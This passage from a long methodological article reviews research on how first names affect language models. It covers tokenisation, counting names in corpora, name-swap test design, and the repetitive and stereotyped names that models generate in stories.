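However, nearly all of the average gap comes from Qwen. The gaps in Llama and Ministral are close to zero, although the models' internal scores may be on slightly different scales. At the output, the average gap had disappeared for fellowships and reversed for hiring and medical concern, so a single-token name could have an advantage halfway through the model and a disadvantage by the end.

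The choice of layer also matters. When the researchers extended the test to eight models, they measured Qwen at layer 30 instead of layer 18 and slightly changed the adjectives and names. Qwen's lending gap fell from 0.154 to −0.070, and its gap for medical concern rose from 0.170 to 0.984. Across the eight models, 23 of the 32 average gaps were positive, which is more than expected by chance but far from universal.

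In a further experiment, Nayeem and Rafiei edited the names' vectors directly, pushing one name in a pair towards "promising" and the other away from it. This shifted the model's later choice between the two candidates in the expected direction for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama. The result shows that this kind of internal difference can affect a decision, but not that splitting a name creates a large enough difference to do so.

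The study can't isolate splitting as a cause, because the researchers did not know how often each name occurred in the models' pretraining text. Two names that are equally common in Florida can differ greatly in how often they appear on the web, and the one that appears more often is more likely to have its own token. The models probably had more text to learn from for the single-token names, and this alone might explain the gaps. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge the problem and describe token status as a predictor, not a cause.

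Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, offer some evidence that splitting a name into more tokens doesn't greatly affect a model's answers. They asked small models which of two names fitted a sentence better. Most of the models tended to choose names given to more babies, but the names they chose most often had about as many tokens on average as the rest. This comparison used averages rather than matched pairs, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

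### Counting names in open corpora

Researchers no longer have to guess how often a name occurs in pretraining text, at least for models with open data. Two free search tools give exact counts:

- infini-gram covers several open corpora. Its documentation, infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, lists the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, at 4.6 trillion tokens. It also lists DCLM-baseline, a large filtered collection of web pages.
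- infini-gram mini, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, introduced, covers DCLM-baseline, an older collection called the Pile, and three months of web pages from early 2025. It can count a short string in under half a second.

Both tools rely on an index that lists every position in a corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. All the places where "Emily" begins are next to each other in this list, so the computer can count them from the positions of the first and last, without rereading the corpus. infini-gram mini stores a compressed form of the list that takes up less than half as much space as the text.

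An exact count of a string is not an exact count of people. infini-gram mini searches raw text, so "Ann" also matches "Anna" and "Annual". Putting a space on each side excludes those but misses "Ann," and "Ann's". To count a first name:

1. Search for the name with a space before it and each common ending after it, such as a space, a comma, a full stop or an apostrophe, and add up the counts.
2. Correct for false matches by reading a random sample, as with list matching.
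3. Divide by the number of people with the name in the 2020 Census table.

Full names are easier to count because they are less ambiguous. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) counted full names in a 3.6-billion-word sample of C4 and made four sets of 100 people, ranging from those mentioned at least 2,000 times to those mentioned 5 to 19 times. It matched the sets on date of birth to test how frequency affected a model's recall of birthdays.

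Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) report the largest recent count in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo 3's pretraining text and counted mentions of 2,000 people, places and other things. They then had OLMo 3 models judge which of two entities was more popular. For people, the larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.837 with the number of mentions.

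That figure overstates the link for most people, because the 400 people were the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned in the researchers' sample. The correlation was 0.602 among the most mentioned and only 0.137 among the least mentioned. Mention counts evidently separate the famous from the obscure, but they do little to predict how a model ranks obscure people against one another.

Other work on OLMo 3 has counted gender without relying on names. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) labelled mentions of 15 occupations as male or female in text used to train the model after pretraining, and found that most of the occupations leaned male. Hamilton and Mimno counted the first name Elias in the model's data, but they were studying its popularity in stories, not comparing groups.

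OLMo 3 could also help separate the effect of splitting from that of frequency. Nayeem and Rafiei found that OLMo 3 splits names exactly as GPT-4 does, which suggests that its developers reused an existing vocabulary instead of building one from their own text. If so, some names should be common in OLMo 3's pretraining text but split, and others rare but whole. Researchers could match whole and split names by how often they appear in that text, then repeat the NameTrace test. If the gap between the two groups disappeared, frequency would be the more likely cause. For a stronger test, researchers could train two small models on the same text, one with whole names and one with split names, so that frequency could not differ.

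## Testing whether a name changes a model's answer

A name can affect a model internally without changing its answer. In the tests by Nayeem and Rafiei, the internal advantage of single-token names disappeared or reversed at the output for three of the four tasks. A name-swap test measures the output directly.

### How to run a name-swap test

1. Write templates in which the name shouldn't matter, such as a maths problem about someone's lollipops. A question about when someone was born won't do. An and Rudinger point out that the answer is 1723 for Adam Smith and 1894 for Bessie Smith. Any pronouns must change with the name.
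2. Choose many names for each group. Emily and Lakisha differ in length, popularity and the famous people who share them, so a single pair can't show which difference matters.
3. Match the groups' names on frequency and on the number of tokens in the model being tested.
4. Run each input several times, because chatbots can give different answers to identical inputs. Comparing a name with itself shows how much variation to expect from chance.
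5. Calculate the result for each name before averaging over the group.

Testing names in one template isn't enough, because the result can depend on the template. Mansfield and colleagues put names into 32 customer-service messages and found that privacy software missed, on average, between 6% and 100% of the names, depending on the message.

Matching names across racial groups is often the hardest step. Mansfield's team found only 21 first names in the mortgage table whose bearers were more than 75% Black. Asian names overlapped so little in frequency with Black and Hispanic names that the team compared Asian names only with white ones. Xiao and colleagues found that the most popular US first names all belonged mainly to white people, so they compared racial groups using names of medium popularity.

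If a group's names are rarer and a model handles rare names badly, people in that group get worse results, but a test that matches names by frequency won't show it. A good study therefore reports results for a representative sample of each group's names, to measure how large the gap is in practice, as well as for matched names, to help explain it.

The last step matters because names within a group can differ a lot. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for one group and 78% for another, with 10 names per group and 1,000 runs per name. Treating all the runs as independent gives a standard error of about 0.6 points for the gap, which makes it look highly significant. But if accuracy typically varies by 3 points between names in the same group, the standard error for comparing the groups is about 1.3 points, and the gap could easily be chance. Testing more names would reduce this error much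 more than adding runs per name.

### Conversations that begin with a name

Smith and Williams tested BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook AI Research, by having two copies of it talk to each other. The first speaker opened with "Hi! My name is" followed by one of 383 names. Each conversation had 12 turns, and the speakers had randomly chosen personas, so the names were the only systematic difference between conversations.

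Smith and Williams generated roughly a million conversations and had a classifier guess the named speaker's gender from each later line. If the lines contained no information about gender, the classifier would be right 50% of the time. The researchers defined bias as the number of percentage points by which the classifier's accuracy exceeded 50%.

| Share of babies with the name who had its usual gender | Bias in percentage points |
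|---|---|
| Under 75% | 0.15 |
| 75% to 95% | 0.53 |
| 95% to 99% | 1.35 |
| Over 99% | 1.53 |

The steady rise is good evidence that BlenderBot responds to the gender associated with a name. The effect is small, since the classifier was right only 51.53% of the time even for the most gendered names. It was strongest soon after the introduction.

The chatbot used words such as "mall", "fashion" and "waitress" more often after women's names, and "finance", "poker" and "warehouse" more often after men's. Some other words on these lists, including "danielle" and "josh", are names the chatbot may have repeated.

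The results for race show why researchers should look at individual names. Of the first replies containing "that name", 92% followed a name associated with white people, but most of these were the same odd reply, all in capital letters, to a speaker called Martha. The phrase "real name" is more worrying, because 96% of its uses followed names associated with Black people.

Smith and Williams conclude that larger models tend to be more biased, though the pattern is weaker than this suggests. The largest version of BlenderBot had the most bias, at 1.40 points on average, but the version with 400 million parameters had less than the one with 90 million (0.20 compared with 0.57).

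The study did not count the names in BlenderBot's training data, so it shows that names affect the model's answers but not whether skew in that data is the cause. BlenderBot could have learned to connect Danielle with fashion from text that mentions women and men equally often.

### Two studies of name frequency

Two studies from 2023 appear to disagree about whether a name's frequency matters. In *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023) put the 200 most common and 200 least common names in the Social Security births file into three-choice questions from the Social IQa dataset. They tested BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa on these questions after training each model on the dataset.

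Accuracy did not differ significantly between common and rare names, but agreement was 1.2% to 2.2% higher for common names, depending on the model. Agreement is the chance that a model gives the same answer for two different names picked at random. If 8 of 10 names lead to the first answer and 2 to the second, agreement is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) ÷ (10 × 9) = 0.64. Gender had no significant effect on accuracy or agreement.

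The paper reports this as the "direct effect" of frequency. The effect is small, and frequency may not be the cause. The rare names included Leuven, a city in Belgium, and Navajo, the name of a people. Rare names are also more likely to be split into several tokens.

Jeoung and colleagues also counted the names in the Social IQa training set by popularity, a partial exception to the lack of published counts for that dataset. The most common tenth of names in the births file accounted for 97% of the mentions. The paper calls this distribution skewed, but a few names also cover most people in real populations, such as Israel's. Establishing whether Social IQa over-represents common names would require comparing it with a random sample of Americans.

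The second study, *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning* (Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues, 2023), tested Flan-T5-XL and GPT-J without training them on the tasks. Each prompt contained five worked examples followed by a question. The researchers replaced the main character's name throughout the prompt with one name from Tzioumis's mortgage table, and repeated this for sets of 200 names. The table shows Flan-T5-XL's accuracy on the test questions. bAbI and CLUTRR are sets of short reasoning puzzles.

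| Test | Original names | Ten best names | Worst name |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI task 12 | 95.5% | 99.0% | 93.0% |
| bAbI task 14 | 77.5% | 79.5% | 76.6% |
| bAbI task 16 | 53.3% | 61.3% | 55.9% |
| CLUTRR | 53.0% | 54.6% | 53.1% |
| GSM8K | 10.5% | 11.3% | 10.1% |

The researchers chose the best and worst names on separate questions, so luck alone is unlikely to explain these results. However, the 8-point gain on task 16 overstates how much the choice of name matters. Even the worst name beat the original ones by 2.6 points, which suggests that using any single name throughout the prompt helped. The figures for the ten best names also come from a majority vote among ten answers, and voting can raise accuracy by itself.

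Goodarzi's team found no correlation between a name's effect on accuracy and the name's frequency, its number of tokens or how predictable it made the prompt. They left the cause as an open question.

| | Jeoung and colleagues | Goodarzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Names compared | The most and least common in the births file | Names in the mortgage table |
| Where the name changed | The question and its possible answers | The worked examples, the question, or both |
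| Models | Trained on the task | Given five examples |
| Link between frequency and accuracy | None after training | None |
| Link between frequency and agreement | Small | Not measured |

The two studies therefore agree on accuracy. Goodarzi's team was also less likely to detect an effect of name frequency, because the mortgage table leaves out the very rare names that Jeoung's team used. Neither study measured how often names appear in the pretraining text, which is the frequency most likely to matter.

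### Maths problems with different names

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each. Changing the names affected models less than changing the numbers did. The "names" in this test included places, foods and currencies as well as people.

Like mentions in the same story, the 50 versions of a template are not independent evidence. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez allowed for this when they retested 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026). Only 8 performed significantly differently on the new versions, even though both names and numbers had changed. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder.

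Accuracy can hide some of a name's effect. If swapping names in 100 problems turns 15 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although 30 answers have changed. *Fragile Reasoning*, by Han, Rizk and Santosh, measured these changes for three open models on 677 GSM8K problems. Between 28.8% and 45.1% of answers changed when the researchers swapped names or reworded numbers, and name swaps had the smaller effect.

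### GSM8K rewritten for six countries

*Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 1,198 GSM8K problems for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname, keeping the numbers and logic the same. Across the 14 models tested, accuracy fell by between 0.3% (about four questions) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

These drops can't be attributed to people's names, because the researchers replaced 54 kinds of detail, including foods, clothes, places and sports. In one problem, Lisa and Peter sell boxes of chocolate bars. In the Pakistani version, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell boxes of sai bhaji, a spinach and lentil dish. A model might get the new version wrong because the characters now have surnames, because a woman has replaced Peter, or because the question now asks how many sai bhaji are in a box.

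Tomar and colleagues also changed names, currencies and everyday details when they adapted GSM8K for five regions. Unfamiliar details evidently don't lower every model's score. Averaged over several prompt styles, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell 13 percentage points on the African version, while Gemma 3 27B's rose 1.3 points on the Chinese one.

One of their examples comes close to a pure name swap. The problem, about Jim watching television and then reading, mentions no food, place or currency. The correct answer is 36 hours. The model Mixtral answered 36 for Jim, 8 for Rohan and Musa, and 12 for Li, Sujin and Ken. However, the researchers chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often names alone cause failures.

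A cleaner design would create four versions of each problem:

| | Original foods and places | Pakistani foods and places |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | A | B |
| Pakistani names | C | D |

The difference between A and C is the effect of changing only the names. If the drop from B to D is larger than the drop from A to C, unfamiliar names do more harm when the setting is also unfamiliar.

### Results from 2026

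*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* retested 2026 frontier models on 1,000 of these maths problems, drawn from 100 templates, and describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the models get nearly everything right. With so few errors to compare, the benchmark can no longer reveal much about the effect of names, so future tests will need harder problems.

*MGSM-Pro* (2026), which tested maths problems in several languages, still found that accuracy fell when the names of people or items changed. The average drop was 1.8 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 4.0 for GPT-OSS 120B and 4.7 for DeepSeek V3. The paper calls this a small drop, though 4.7 points is enough to change the order of models on many leaderboards. Because items changed too, the effect of people's names alone could be smaller.

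*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compared names from seven nationalities with the letters X and Y in logic questions. For 23 of 29 models, the largest gap between any nationality's names and the letters was at most 4.7 points. The largest of seven gaps would usually be above zero by chance alone, so many of these models may have no real preference.

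The clear exception was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 13 to 34 points lower with names than with letters. Its refusal rate ranged from 46% for Indian names to 87% for Japanese ones. On the questions it did answer, its accuracy differed by only about 6 points between nationalities. Researchers should count refusals separately from wrong answers, since the two would probably need different remedies.

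### When a system has to find the name

Some systems have to detect names, and their mistakes directly harm the people named. Hospitals use de-identification software to remove patients' names before sharing records, and companies use similar tools to mask personal data. If a tool misses one group's names more often, people in that group are more exposed to identity theft and other misuse of their data.

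We saw earlier that these tools' errors are a problem for counting names. The audits that found those errors are also name-swap tests, and they show how much matching the names can matter. Mansfield and colleagues tested three tools on names from mortgage data, matched for frequency, and on unmatched names from New York births. The table shows the percentage of names each tool missed.

| Tool and name list | Black | Hispanic | White |
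|---|---|---|---|
| Google, matched | 18.1% | 12.4% | 18.5% |
| Google, unmatched | 56.3% | 34.2% | 29.2% |
| Amazon, matched | 20.0% | 28.4% | 21.3% |
| Amazon, unmatched | 28.9% | 20.1% | 26.9% |
| Microsoft Presidio, matched | 29.5% | 24.7% | 20.0% |
| Microsoft Presidio, unmatched | 32.6% | 21.2% | 25.9% |

Google's tool missed Black names almost twice as often as white ones, but the gap disappeared when the names were matched for frequency. Rarity may explain much of the original gap, but one list contains adults and the other children, so the lists also differ in age. The matched list has only 20 Black names, so a few unusual ones could have a large effect. The paper credits its frequencies to the 2010 Census, which published no first names, so it is unclear which population the researchers used for matching.

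Which group fares worst also depends on the tool. On the matched list, it is Black people for Presidio and Hispanic people for Amazon.

Full names are easier to detect. The tools missed 7% to 13% of the full names of members of Congress overall, but all three still missed Black members' names more often than white members' names.

Xiao's team used more realistic documents. They put names into 100 hospital notes, which averaged almost 13,000 characters, and made 16,000 versions containing 116,160 mentions of names. Most of the nine tools performed significantly differently depending on the race or gender associated with a name, or on the name's popularity. Most also did worse when a name suggested one gender and the surrounding text another, so a swap has to change the pronouns too.

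### A chatbot that knows the user's name

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* tested whether a user's own name changes ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the researchers took the first messages of real conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They did this for six models over millions of conversations. Another language model compared the replies and judged whether any difference reinforced a harmful stereotype.

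ChatGPT's replies vary by chance, so the researchers subtracted the number of reply pairs that reversed a stereotype from the number that matched it. For example, if 12 of 1,000 pairs advise Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor, and 9 do the opposite, the net rate is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%.

Across random English messages, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in the accuracy or clarity of replies by gender or race.

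The measured bias was 3 to 12 times higher before OpenAI applied reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining that rewards preferred replies. When a user named Melissa asked what 44:4 was, an early version of GPT-4o mini answered that it was a ratio of adults to infants. For a user named Anthony, the answer was a ratio used in genetic algorithms. The finished model answered both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Skew in pretraining text could therefore affect a model in ways that later training mostly hides.

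The results are less certain for race than for gender, because the judging model's ratings matched human ratings less closely. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the private conversations, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The method holds each message fixed, so it misses any bias that depends on how different groups write or what they ask about.

Small changes in wording can also make a name effect disappear. When researchers asked ChatGPT to suggest 5 projects for "ECE", it suggested either educational or engineering projects, and how often it chose each depended on which of two names the user had. When they replaced "5" with "some", the proportions were the same for both names.

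### Names compared with other signals

A model that ignores names may still treat groups differently. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The researchers indicated the user's race through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations, or an explicit label such as "Black male".

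For each request, they measured how far the signal moved the answer from the one the model gave without it. They then checked whether two signals moved the same answers in the same direction. A correlation of 1 would mean the two patterns matched perfectly.

| Signals compared, for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
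| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other signals | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other signals | 0.49 |

The 0.99 correlation between the three name lists is weak evidence that they measure race equally well, even though they had few names in common. The correlation between Black and white names was also about 0.99, so most of the change probably came from telling the model any name at all.

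When names signalled the user's race, the models gave Black and white users nearly the same answers on average. Dialect and explicit labels often produced gaps, sometimes in opposite directions. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, for example, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. A name-swap test that finds no difference therefore doesn't show that a model treats Black and white users alike. It is still the right way to test whether the names in a dataset matter.

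### Training on datasets that differ only in names

None of these tests can show that skewed training data caused a difference, because they change the name only after training. To test the cause, researchers would have to change the names in the training text:

1. Make several versions of one dataset that are identical except for the names and matching pronouns. One could keep the original skew, another match the population, and a third reverse the skew.
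2. Train several models on each version, using the same settings but different random starting points.
3. Give every model the same name-swap test.
4. Check whether the gap between groups differs more between versions than between models trained on the same version.

Here is an example with invented results. The figures show how many percentage points more accurate each model is with men's names than with women's.

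| Names in the training text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% men's | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 50% men's | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 40% men's | −1.2 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −1.0 |

The gap shrinks and then reverses as the share of men's names falls, so the names in this dataset must cause much of it. The 1.5-point gap that remains in the balanced version must come from something else, such as earlier training.

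This experiment changes more than frequency. Turning Tom into Anna in a story about football adds a woman's name, but it also weakens the link between football and men. To isolate frequency, researchers could swap two names from the same group throughout the text, such as Emily and Emilee. The stories and the number of women would stay the same, but Emilee would become the common name. If the model then handled Emilee better than before, frequency would be the cause.

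Parts of this experiment have already been done. Xiao's team got higher recall from spaCy by training it on diverse names instead of only popular ones, which is good evidence that training names affect a tool that finds names. Smith and Williams tuned the chatbot BlenderBot on its own chats, with either the original or scrambled names, and the version tuned on scrambled names showed much less bias.

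Both experiments changed only the last stage of training. An and Rudinger balanced the names at that stage for a commonsense test and saw little improvement, which suggests that BERT had already learned its associations during pretraining. Testing that would require training models from scratch on each version of the text. Using small models would make this practical, though the results might not carry over to much larger ones.

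## Comparing the names models write with the population

Besides swapping names in a model's input, researchers can count the names in the stories it writes. The method is much the same as for a crowdsourced dataset, except that researchers can generate as many stories as their budget allows.

### Sampling names from a model

1. Write many prompts that ask for a character without stating a name, gender or ethnicity.
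2. Record the model version, the date and the settings, and keep them fixed.
3. Run each prompt many times, always in a new conversation, so that earlier names can't influence later ones.
4. Extract the names and check a sample by hand.
5. Report each group's share and representation ratio, and report the effective number of names separately.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling prompts, just as a study of crowdworkers would resample workers.

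Voss, in *AI Names*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character in a novel, 100 times for each kind of character.

| Character | Most frequent full name | Most frequent first name |
|---|---|---|
| A software developer | Marcus Chen (100) | Marcus (100) |
| A woman living in York | Eleanor Hartley (50) | Eleanor (100) |
| A spaceship pilot | Kira Voss (31) | Kira (66) |
| A plumber | Mario Castellano (17) | Frank (47) |
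| The protagonist | Mara Chen (11) | Elena (40) |

The York women had 15 different full names, but all had the first name Eleanor. The gender balance also depends on the prompt. All the software developers had a man's name, while 86 of the 100 protagonists had a woman's. Running the developer prompt another thousand times would probably just produce more developers named Marcus Chen.

### Ten models and 106 occupations

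Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model to write the opening of a story whose main character had a full name and a given occupation. Each model wrote 75 openings for each of 106 occupations, all in separate conversations, for a total of 7,950. A program then classified the characters' gender by name, and it matched the researchers' hand labels for 98.77% of 3,000 stories.

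Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of the main characters in the stories. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, while men reached that share in only 5. Men hold 47.3% of the jobs in the median occupation according to US labour statistics, but the median male share in the stories was below 20% for every model.

The order of the occupations changed much less. The researchers ranked the occupations by their share of men, then compared that ranking with the labour statistics and with a 2003 study of how masculine or feminine people consider each job. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of occupations that come in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that come in opposite orders.

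| Model | Average gap in men's share, compared with labour statistics | Tau with labour statistics | Tau with stereotype ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −14 points | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | −19 points | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −20 points | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −18 points | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | −29 points | 0.56 | 0.64 |

A tau of 0.64 means that about 82% of the pairs of jobs come in the same order in both rankings. Tau depends only on order, so a model can write far too many women and still keep the stereotypes. If women's share rose from 5% to 40% among mechanics, from 40% to 85% among lawyers and from 90% to 99% among nurses, every job would have more women but the order would be the same.

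All ten models matched the stereotype ratings better than they matched the labour statistics, and Chen and colleagues conclude that models mirror perceptions more than reality. I would not rely on that comparison much, because the two taus differ by only 0.03 to 0.12 and the labour statistics use broader categories, so writers and authors share a single figure. Coarser data would lower the agreement even if the models followed the real workforce.

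Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training produced the surplus of women, because GPT-2 XL, an older model that had none, wrote male protagonists in 82% of its stories. That is plausible, but GPT-2 XL also learned from different text. Comparing one recent model before and after post-training would be a cleaner test.

### Who gets which role

For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 short texts from five models from 2023: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Each model answered each of 100 prompts about school, work and relationships 1,000 times. Half the prompts gave the characters equal power, and the rest gave one character more, such as a star student mentoring a struggling one.

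The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and titles, and race from first names by fractional assignment. Their main table came from the records of 27.4 million Florida voters. That table has no separate category for Pacific Islanders or for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, so for these groups they used names from Wikipedia.

In the equal-footing stories, 71.0% to 84.1% of characters were white, depending on the model and topic. Their median representation ratio was between 1.25 and 1.34. For the other groups, the median ranged from 0.22 (Middle Eastern or North African characters in work stories) to 0.66 (Pacific Islanders in work stories). Hardly any character had a name whose bearers were more than 24% Pacific Islander, or more than 10% American Indian or Alaska Native.

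Fractional assignment can produce both the ratio of 0.66 and that absence. Suppose Pacific Islanders are 0.3% of the population and 0.2% of the people called John. A model that called every character John would score 0.67 for Pacific Islanders without using any distinctive names. The absence is hard to interpret because a Florida table is likely to contain few names for which even 10% of the people are American Indian or Alaska Native. Drawing names at random from the same table would show how many such names to expect.

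The evidence on roles is stronger. These are the counts for school stories, across all five models.

| Name | Equal footing | Star student | Struggling student | Struggling ÷ star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 | 0.40 |
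| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |

Almost all the Marias in the school stories are struggling students. Counting names alone would miss this and make Hispanic characters seem well represented, because there are more Marias than Johns across all the stories. Unlike Maria, Priya and Amari have star roles, but only in stories written by PaLM 2.

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2025) write that minority characters are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to appear in a subordinate role than in an empowering one. The direction is clear for most names, but the largest ratios depend on a handful of stories. In the published abstract, they report that Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. If Claude had made him a star student five times, the ratio would have been 276. All five models are three years old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

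### A few names in most stories

Newer studies mainly measure how often models repeat names. Between May and July 2026, Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German, based on either five pictures or a list of what the pictures showed. The table covers about 200 stories per model, all written from the list, without special instructions about names. The last column is approximately the effective number of names, which is 1 divided by the chance of a shared name.

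| Model | Most frequent name | Chance that two characters share a name | Effective number of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Elias (75) | 18.8% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara (74) | 15.1% | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68) | 9.1% | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Mira (19) | 3.8% | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Leo (23) | 3.2% | 31 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias (30) | 3.2% | 31 |

The chance that two characters shared a name averaged 7.3%, equivalent to having about 14 equally common names. Jacob, the most common name among American babies born in 2008, made up only 0.7% of them, so the chance that two babies shared a name can't have been much higher than that. Popular names can also be overused. In French, Leo was the most common name among both characters (16.6%) and babies born in 2020 (0.7%), a representation ratio of about 24.

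Favourite names differ sharply between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used Elias 10,752 times per million words and produced most of the mentions of the name that Hamilton and Mimno found, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used it 9 times per million. The ranking of names also depends on whether stories or mentions are counted. Elias appeared in more stories than Mara (26.5% against 16.7%), but Mara had more than twice as many mentions, nearly all of them from GPT-5.4-Mini.

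A model's favourite names also change between versions. In March 2026, *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) asked nine versions of Claude for biographies of fictional experts. Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4, 30% from the later Opus 4.5 and 6% from Sonnet 4.6. Each version answered only 30 prompts, so 6% means two answers. The paper attributes the decline to deliberate suppression, but retraining could also make a name less common by accident. Aris Thorne appeared in 93% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

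Brzozowski and Chung also report that Claude pairs Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen far more often than expected by chance, but their figures imply a more modest effect. When they asked for two characters, the pair appeared in 26 of 270 answers, about twice the 13 expected if the names were independent. Sonnet 4 produced the pair most often, 7 times against an expected 5.4.

### Why models repeat names

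The three main candidate causes are sampling settings, the frequency of names in the training text, and preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people or an automated judge rate highly.

Sampling settings are the easiest to rule out as the main cause. A model picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities, which a setting called temperature adjusts. Temperatures below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. Brzozowski and Chung used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and still got Aris Thorne in 93% of Gemini's answers.

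How often names appear in the training data explains part of the pattern. The table uses Hamilton and Mimno's figures for the stories in OLMo 3's public post-training data (the text used after pretraining) and for the stories that OLMo wrote.

| | Elara | Elias | Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per million words of post-training stories | 108 | 53 | 22 |
| Per million words of OLMo's own stories | 6,625 | 893 | 85 |
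| Increase | 61 times | 17 times | 4 times |

The three names come in the same order in both rows, so frequency may well influence which name the model writes most often, but it can't explain the size of the increase. Raising each name's frequency to the power of 2.7 gives almost exactly the proportions in OLMo's stories, as one would expect if some process had sharpened the model's distribution over names and increased the leading name's share most. This is at most weak evidence, because there are only three names and they were chosen for being common in the output.

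Preference training could cause this sharpening. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research in which it made models' answers less varied, possibly because human raters favour familiar text. The OLMo data fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Hamilton and Mimno searched for 11 words typical of model-written stories, including the three names and "lighthouse". At least one appeared in 3.0% of the stories used as example answers, 8.0% of those used for preference training and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. The later stages therefore changed both the training method and the share of stories containing these words. Counting names in the same model after each stage, with and without those stories, would separate the two effects.

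Models can produce a wider range of names than they usually do. Mozo Quesada's team had models write stories with placeholders, then suggest five sets of names with a probability for each. The team picked one set according to those probabilities, which cut the chance of a shared name by 89% on average. Forbidding a model's 20 most frequent names worked less well, because other names became frequent instead. Gemma 3 27B, for example, produced 44 characters called Hemlock and 36 called Fitzwilliam.

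### Generated text in later datasets

Repetition matters more now that models write some of the text crowdworkers used to write. A single model can write an entire dataset, whereas even the busiest ROCStories worker wrote only a small part of that collection. In the English stories that Mozo Quesada's team collected, 18% of the named characters were called Elara. If text like this supplied a tenth of the named characters in a new dataset, and none of the other characters had that name, Elara would still account for 1.8% of them, more than twice Jacob's share of American births in 2008.

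A name that one model uses often can also pass to another model. Brzozowski and Chung began their study after finding the name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" in models that other researchers had trained on text from Claude. The name also appeared in training sets on five unrelated subjects.

Invented names have reached public records too. On Zenodo, a repository for research papers, the two researchers found 1,655 records that cited nonexistent journals. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. A count of academic authors' names from such records may include people who don't exist.

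Generated descriptions of people may be more stereotyped than the human ones they replace. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompts that crowdworkers had answered, such as a request to imagine being Black and describe oneself. The models used more words from published lists of racial stereotypes than the crowdworkers did, though only flattering or neutral ones such as "tall" and "athletic". Word lists are a crude measure, because GPT-3.5 used more of the words listed as Black stereotypes when describing white people than when describing Black people.

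### Names sampled from official records

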